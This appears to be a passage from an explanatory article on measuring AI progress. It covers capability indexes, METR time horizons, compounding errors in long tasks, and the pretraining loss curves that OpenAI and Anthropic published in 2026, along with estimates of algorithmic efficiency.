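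The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 in the 2025 paper but 150 on the public index, where Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It is therefore meaningless to call a model with an ECI of 150 a quarter more capable than one with 120.

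Differences between scores are a better basis for comparison. According to Epoch AI, a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model started.

That equality depends on the S-shaped curve being right for every benchmark. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and would keep the models in nearly the same order but change the gaps between them. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If most new ones test coding and mathematics, a model that is strong in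 those subjects will gain points even if it has improved at nothing else.

### Time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in units of human time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates time horizons. Software engineers usually make about four attempts in total at each of 228 tasks, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures.

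The formula that METR (2026) gives for the horizon at any success rate implies the following curve:

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, this comes to two hours if *β* is 1 and half an hour if *β* is 0.5.

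A model's time horizon is the amount of human labour, done in sequence, that the model can replace at a given success rate. METR (2026) stresses that it is not how long the model can work on its own, since the model usually works much faster than a person.

Unlike ECI, the time horizon has a real zero and a real unit, so four hours is twice two hours. But a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable, and the same multiple can be a bigger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold increases. They warn that the relationship between length and difficulty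 could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than METR has tested.

The figures for the newest models are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in March at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. The trend over time is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, adds that the data fit exponential and faster-than-exponential growth equally well. Moss also estimates that the published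 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they ignore how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

Horizons are even shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam obtained the benchmark horizons by converting ECI scores into METR's units, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. If Moss is right, METR's method of calculating 80% horizons accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining gap would be three or four times, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

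METR has begun testing messier work by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon measured on software tasks that a program can mark is weak evidence of how well models exercise the judgement this work needs. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

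A steady rise in ECI and an exponential rise in time horizon can be the same trend plotted on two scales. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), so equal steps in the score correspond to equal multiples of the horizon. When the index was launched, five points of ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which by their conversion formula corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long.

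### Small errors in long tasks

Long tasks are where a small gain in accuracy can matter most. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model of a task with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing *H* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *H* times, or *p^H*. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *H* gives

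*H = ln s / ln p*

For an even chance of success, *s* is 0.5. At 99% accuracy the length is 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length finished half the time | Length finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

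Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% adds half a percentage point to a test score but doubles the length of task the model can finish. When errors are rare, that length is about 0.7 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. Successive doublings therefore require accuracy gains of half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, which would look like stagnation on a test of single steps.

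However, longer tasks could still require far more compute. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the length of task a model can complete would take the same 90-fold increase in compute as halving that loss. Experiments are needed to measure how error rates on real tasks depend on loss.

Sinha and colleagues ran a test in which the steps were as easy as possible. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

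All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. But larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not appear to shrink as models got larger. Each family had at most four sizes, so the team did not try to fit a scaling law.

Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of a correct total within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have dropped along the way. The growing text might have confused the model, or its earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these causes, the team inserted wrong answers into the conversation history at chosen rates and measured accuracy at turn 100.

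Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. This decline almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion weights. But the more errors the record contained, the more often a model made a new one, and greater size did not reduce this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that pretraining is responsible, because it teaches a model to continue a text the way it began. The formula's assumption that errors are independent is therefore false for these models, and the formula overstates how long a task they can complete.

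Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Removing their earlier reasoning from the record may also have protected them.

In a final test, the team gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The gaps between these models would probably have been much smaller on a test of single additions.

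Adding numbers from a list is far simpler than most paid work, and the team calls success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. The formula doesn't account for the fact that in real tasks the plan may be wrong and steps differ in difficulty. It also leaves out error correction, though a programmer or an AI agent can often run the code, notice a mistake and fix it, so one error need not ruin the task.

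### Can developers predict particular abilities?

Multiplying probabilities is also central to a dispute about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. In 2022 a team led by Jason Wei at Google collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones abruptly did well. The team called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored.

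Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. As its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 65%, 80% and 95%, its score goes from 3% to 12%, 33% and 77%. When the Stanford team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

This explains some of the jumps, but they can still be harmful and hard to forecast. A user who needs a working program can't use one that is only partly correct. A forecaster would have to know which smaller skill to measure and how many times the task requires it. Benchmark scores at the bottom of the S-shaped curve give almost no indication of when the steep part will begin.

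Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, review earlier attempts to predict benchmark scores and describe the scores as noisy and only weakly related to the loss. This matches their own data, in which a model that has only been pretrained often scores lower than another such model trained with less compute.

They therefore asked how high a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can score after fine-tuning and other later training, which matters more to a developer with a budget. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks and, for each level of compute, estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed. This upper boundary rises with compute along an S-shaped curve. At 10²⁴ operations, it is 83% for following instructions (IFEval), 56% for MMLU-Pro, 54% for the hardest problems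 in a mathematics test (MATH) and 42% for advanced science questions (GPQA).

To test whether the boundaries last, researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against openly available models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept moving up, so a given amount of compute produced more ability as training methods improved. Overall, the curves had an average calibration error of 2.2 percentage points on newer models, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute improved the forecast modestly.

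MMLU-Pro was one of the stable benchmarks, which gives some support to Shukla's decision to plot models from different years on one curve. Models that have only been pretrained already score close to the boundary on this test. They score well below it in mathematics and instruction following, where later training makes up much of the difference. So a plateau on a knowledge test is a poor guide to what the same compute can achieve in mathematics.

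### Without a natural scale

Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, how many questions it answers correctly and how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Converting any of these measures into an amount of intelligence requires a formula, and no experiment has established one. People's sense of which models are smarter can't determine the formula, because any formula that ranks the models in the same order fits equally well, even if it gives different gaps between them.

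Treating ability as proportional to the time horizon gives odd results. By Cotra's account, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had about twelve. On that measure, AI would have gained more ability in those months than in its whole previous history. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this. The logarithm is also a choice, but it may be a reasonable one because the time people need for a task tends to multiply as the task gets harder.

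Sinha and colleagues give an economic reason for judging models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Employers pay for people's time, so a model that can do longer tasks may be worth more, even if its scores on short tests barely move. This is a fair argument about value, but a model that completes an eight-hour task in half of its attempts does not replace eight hours of paid work, because someone has to check the result and redo the failures.

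On any scale, a model that beats another on nearly every test is more capable in the areas the tests cover. A sudden change of pace, such as the faster rise in ECI since 2024, also remains after any smooth rescaling. The faster pace could partly reflect a change in the tests, since many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time. Gradual acceleration, however, can appear or disappear when a chart's axis is changed to a logarithmic scale.

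We can answer questions about a particular job without a general scale of ability. For example, a company can measure how often a model closes support tickets correctly, what each ticket costs, and how much more compute it takes to halve the number of mistakes.

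## Has pretraining at the leading labs slowed down?

OpenAI's pretraining made little progress from 2023 to 2025 and a great deal in 2026, while Anthropic's improved more steadily. The public learned this only in November and December 2026, when the two companies published the losses of their models. Until then, people had used leaks, product launches and benchmark scores to argue about whether pretraining had slowed.

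### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 the technology site The Information reported that Orion, the OpenAI model also covered in Bloomberg's story, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That month Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he said at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end". He compared data to a fossil fuel because its supply is limited, while computing power keeps growing.

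The claim that pretraining had plateaued is separate from the claim that training data would run out, because a lab can observe a plateau in its own results, while the end of the data was a forecast. Epoch AI estimated that public text would probably last until at least 2026, so a shortage of it could hardly explain a plateau in 2024.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and found it a little better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API that July.

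The team that built GPT-4.5 judged it by a different standard, which was whether its loss had fallen as far as planned. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team thinks of pretraining as compression. A model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in the world that the text describes, so a small fall in loss can change its behaviour a lot. The press reports did not settle whether GPT-4.5's loss had fallen as far as planned.

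### The sceptics' case

In March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus had predicted trouble in an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He argued that researchers had shown that models predict words better as they scale, but that predicting words is not the deep comprehension true AI would need. He also argued that scaling laws are observations, like the old trend in computer chips known as Moore's law, so they might stop holding at any time.

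Three years later, Marcus thought events had proved him right. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who conceded in late 2024 that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and welcomed some scepticism. Marcus's main evidence is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Musk promised it would be the smartest AI on Earth, but Karpathy found that it sometimes made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling, and when Marcus used it, it described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened.

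Marcus was hardly more hopeful about the industry's next idea, letting models reason for longer. Companies demonstrated it mostly on mathematics and programming, where they can generate huge amounts of training data and check it automatically, and he doubted that it would work as well in the open-ended real world. He also thought the money would run out, because companies that all knew much the same methods were fighting a price war over unreliable products, and many would never recover their investment.

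Grok 3 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under Hoffmann's formula, 15 times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about a third, so the formula gave no reason to expect the mistakes to disappear. Marcus's argument about comprehension is harder to test, because loss curves can't confirm or refute it. His description of the industry as "making mild improvements" is hard to reconcile with later results, since by late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. But as he had said, automatic checking works best on proofs.

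Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Small recent models often beat much larger older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) does better than Falcon 180B (2023), which has more than 20 times as many weights. Hooker credits better data and techniques applied after pretraining. She adds that many of a large network's weights are redundant, and that the network uses much of its capacity to memorise rare cases, which takes a lot of compute.

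Her comparison is less dramatic when measured in compute. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it has about a twentieth as many weights. That is still a large improvement in a single year, and it shows that size is a poor guide to capability when methods are changing. Size still helped when methods were similar, since Meta's larger Llama 3 was better than the small one.

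### OpenAI publishes its losses

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made OpenAI's record public on November 22. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He acknowledges that competitors can learn from the figures where OpenAI stands, but considers it more urgent for the industry to agree on safety measures. He wants developers to set common limits on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

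OpenAI kept a fixed set of its internal code out of training and measured how well each model predicts it. It calls the result log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The values below come from articles in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The third column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

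| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with these levels. Fluent conversation came at about 0.99, with GPT-3.5. Useful step-by-step reasoning came at about 0.91, with GPT-4, and became the starting point for later reasoning models. Below 0.8, models made big advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. At about 0.76, they began to solve open mathematical problems, and soon after OpenAI's staff switched to such a model, solutions appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki expects further important abilities between 0.70 and 0.68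 but doesn't know what they will be.

Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after seeing both. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The later models also had far more reinforcement learning, which raises ability without lowering the loss, as Pachocki notes. The list therefore records what happened at OpenAI, and another lab's models might acquire the same abilities at a different loss.

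The loss fell by only 0.011 in the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

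GPT-4.5 did predict better than GPT-4, with a loss 0.037 lower. Hoffmann's formula implies that ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by about 30%. The irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, but it must be below 0.68 if Pachocki expects models to reach that figure. Suppose it is 0.65. GPT-4's reducible loss would then be 0.263, and a 30% cut would have brought GPT-4.5's total loss down to about 0.83. Its actual loss was 0.876, so it achieved a little under half of the expected improvement. A lower irreducible loss would make the shortfall larger. This is a rough check, since Karpathy's figure for compute is an estimate and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to web text instead of code. Still, it gives some support to the reports of 2024, because it suggests that OpenAI's largest model may have fallen short in prediction as well as in its users' judgment.

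### The acceleration of 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had given losses for 13 models, and METR fitted two connected straight lines to them, leaving out the newest, unreleased one. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year, and the second, which starts in February 2026, falls by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. If OpenAI continued at the faster pace from its unreleased model onwards, its loss would pass through Pachocki's next range, from 0.70 to 0.68, in the first months of 2027.

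From a scaling law alone, one would expect the yearly falls in loss to shrink. If compute grows fourfold every year, the reducible loss in Hoffmann's formula falls by about 19% a year. A reducible loss of 0.25 would fall by 0.048 in the first year, 0.039 in the second and 0.031 in the third. For the yearly falls to become seven times larger, either developers must have increased compute much faster than before or found much better methods, or something in the measurement must have changed.

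gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* for a mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs used. In gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and scale up several times in quick succession. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

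Pachocki's account is compatible with this. According to 自由時報, he credits the gains of 2026 mainly to long-running research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research. But he thinks AI could begin to produce a series of breakthroughs in pretraining as early as 2027.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep line should flatten once it has used its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. The average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall in loss of about 0.04 a year, might then be a better guide than either of METR's lines. That average is nearly twice METR's early rate but about a quarter of the later one. If AI is beginning to speed up research, the steep line should continue or get steeper. Eight or nine months of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether the faster progress is temporary or a new trend.

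Another puzzle is that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index maintained by METR shows a matching break in early 2026. In a note of December 5, METR researchers suggested that ability depends on how well the pretrained model predicts and how efficiently it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. The balance between the two has shifted at OpenAI. Models could therefore have improved through longer reasoning while the loss was flat, and through better prediction once it began to fall again, without a visible change in the overall trend. That would also be consistent with the Epoch index starting to rise faster in 2024, as reasoning models arrived. METR has not tested this possible explanation. The same mismatch would appear if the measurement exaggerated the fall in loss.

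### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which reports the losses of its own models. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool but opposes using it alone as a limit, partly because it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning.

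| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each test their models on their own data and report the loss in their own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's reported losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that Claude predicts better. From first to last, each company's released models cut the loss by a little under a quarter, but these percentages aren't comparable either, because the two sets of text may contain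 very different amounts of irreducible loss. The same percentage could be most of the possible improvement on one and a small part of it on the other.

The two labs' loss curves also have different shapes. Anthropic had a flat stretch too, with three consecutive Sonnet models at 0.279, but it lasted only about eight months from first release to last. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat record before then. This favours gw's explanation, because if new methods or AI-assisted research had sped up the whole industry sevenfold, a lab without a long stall should also show a sharp bend.

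Even Anthropic's milder acceleration depends on which models you count. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview. Since then, it has fallen by 0.02 to 0.03 a year across the released models, depending on the endpoint, or by about 0.043 a year if the endpoint is the unreleased November model.

But that comparison dates released models by when customers get them and internal models by an earlier stage of development. According to 机器之心, Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2 with practically the same loss. This difference in dating explains some of the apparent acceleration at the end of the curve. On the other hand, the loss of Anthropic's internal models fell by 0.013 between August and November, which would be a very fast pace if it lasted, though there are only three of these models.

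### How good are the measurements?

OpenAI says that its set of held-out code is small. This matters less for comparisons between models, because they all predict the same code. An unusually hard file raises every model's loss and leaves the differences between them about the same. The more serious problem is that one company's code is a narrow sample of human writing. AI developers have put great effort into improving their models' programming in recent years. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training text, its models would predict code better without necessarily predicting text about history or medicine any better. Newer models' training text may also cover programming tools that didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

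Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also distort comparisons of loss between models. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with errors that add up to 900. If the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.90. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 950 longer tokens, the average is 0.947. This difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the published figures don't correct for the change.

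If they don't, the newer models look worse than they are, because a larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens. OpenAI's pretraining would have stalled less between 2023 and 2025 than the curve suggests, GPT-4.5 would have come closer to its forecast, and the 2026 acceleration would be smaller than sevenfold. The change can't explain the steep fall itself, unless OpenAI later switched to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

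Toby Ord, who had called the returns from scaling extremely poor, worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it's possible. Kaplan makes the worry more concrete by describing several ways a developer could change the loss without changing the quality of the finished model. One is to alter how the learning rate falls at the end of training, the detail that misled his own team in 2020. Another is to format the test data differently from the training data. He raises them because a lab under a legal limit would have reason to make its loss look high. But a lab could also make such changes for ordinary technical reasons and accidentally bend the curve.

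Anthropic's figures also show continued progress, and a quirk of OpenAI's code or tokenizer would not affect them. But they don't confirm the sevenfold acceleration. OpenAI could test that by reporting the same 13 models' loss on several kinds of text, per character instead of per token. If the bend appeared in novels and scientific papers as well as in code, it would be hard to dismiss as a quirk.

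### Progress per year and progress per unit of compute

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining is still improving. Throughout 2025, he had maintained that it was improving but had become boring next to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's curve supports him about the present, because the loss could not have fallen from 0.876 to 0.761 by late 2026 if pretraining had reached a permanent limit in 2024. But "boring" is a generous word for OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and 2025, and Sutskever's plateau is a fair description of that period.

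The curves are less useful for judging whether developers are running out of text. Developers can generate new code and check it automatically, so a shortage of good human prose might have little effect on how well a model predicts code but still slow its progress in other areas.

Raschka would still like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Both companies plotted loss against dates, which shows progress per year, but the doubling claim is about progress per unit of compute.

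The missing information makes a big difference. The table shows how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to get from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's, assuming that Hoffmann's exponent of about 0.15 applies to OpenAI's code and that methods stayed the same.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed to go from 0.876 to 0.761 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.5 times |
| 0.50 | about 11 times |
| 0.65 | about 100 times |

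The first row is unrealistic because some of any program's text is unpredictable, but nobody knows which of the other two rows is closer to the truth. If OpenAI used 11 times the compute, the result could mean ordinary returns under one assumption and excellent returns under another. Pachocki says the unknown lower limit is a weakness of his measure, because a small fall close to that limit would be a large advance.

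About compute, Anthropic has disclosed only that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. The models' losses were well below those of earlier models, so more compute can't be the whole explanation, and Hooker is right that compute alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. But an upper bound that covers most of a year's models is too loose to show how much Anthropic's models improved with each doubling of compute. To show that, a lab would have to publish the compute used for each point on its curve, ideally with a few models trained by the same method at different sizes.

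## How much of the progress comes from compute and how much from better methods?

Better methods probably account for half or more of AI's recent progress. The share is uncertain, partly because some methods bring large gains only in large training runs. A chart of capability against compute, such as Shukla's for MMLU-Pro, can't show the share because developers were also improving their training text and methods while increasing compute.

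### How better methods act like extra compute

Researchers try to separate the effects of compute and better methods by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a training method needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. If last year's method needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and this year's needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. A developer who uses 100 units with the new method gets a model that would have taken 400 units with the old one. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

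The table applies Hoffmann's exponent of about 0.15 to an imaginary year in which compute grows fourfold and efficiency sixfold.

| Change | Growth in effective compute | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, same methods | 4 times | 19% |
| Better methods, same compute | 6 times | 24% |
| Both | 24 times | 38% |

Someone who attributed the whole 38% fall in reducible loss to the quadrupling of compute would calculate an exponent of 0.34, more than twice the true one, and would expect far too much from the next quadrupling. But if methods have contributed a lot, progress depends less on ever-larger training runs than many sceptics assume.

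### Estimates of the yearly gain

In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In the paper that introduced the method behind ECI, Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate from benchmark scores. They assumed that

*C = k · ln F + b*

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they needed models of different sizes that shared the same methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave them enough scores, and *k* averaged 0.168. With *k* fixed, they could calculate *b* for other leading models and see how fast it rose. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

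The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so on these figures better methods account for a little over half of the rise. Their share is 47% if *k* comes from Llama 2 alone and 73% if it comes from Llama 3.1. The yearly efficiency gain is even less certain, because *k* is in an exponent. The gain is fourfold with the Llama 2 value of *k* and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 value, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

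The same figures imply that doubling compute without changing methods adds roughly 0.116 to the capability score (0.168 × ln 2), which lengthens a model's time horizon by about half under the paper's conversion. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much compute. These estimates come from a few older models, and Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so that family's slope reflects extra weights rather than extra data.

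"Methods" here also includes the quality of the training text, which is part of *b*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the creators of one newer, carefully filtered dataset claim a tenfold gain.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including the training that follows pretraining. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The result may depend heavily on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their level of capability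 and so made the models that caught up with them look especially efficient.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of that year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations, which is consistent with that claim. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this limit covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less. A commenter on that post noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

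Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need compute to find better methods. Most ideas fail, and researchers have to train models to find out which ones work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that progress at large scale depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. If a lab spends a billion dollars on experiments and the result halves the cost of its next training run, the whole gain appears as better methods in the efficiency estimates above.

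### Methods that need scale

Efficiency estimates usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho's 2024 study implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't account for that much progress, so they tested the assumption. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, so some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for improvements that the researchers hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times.

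The largest missing piece was the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. The team compared it with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. As compute grew, the Transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times more efficient at a lower one.

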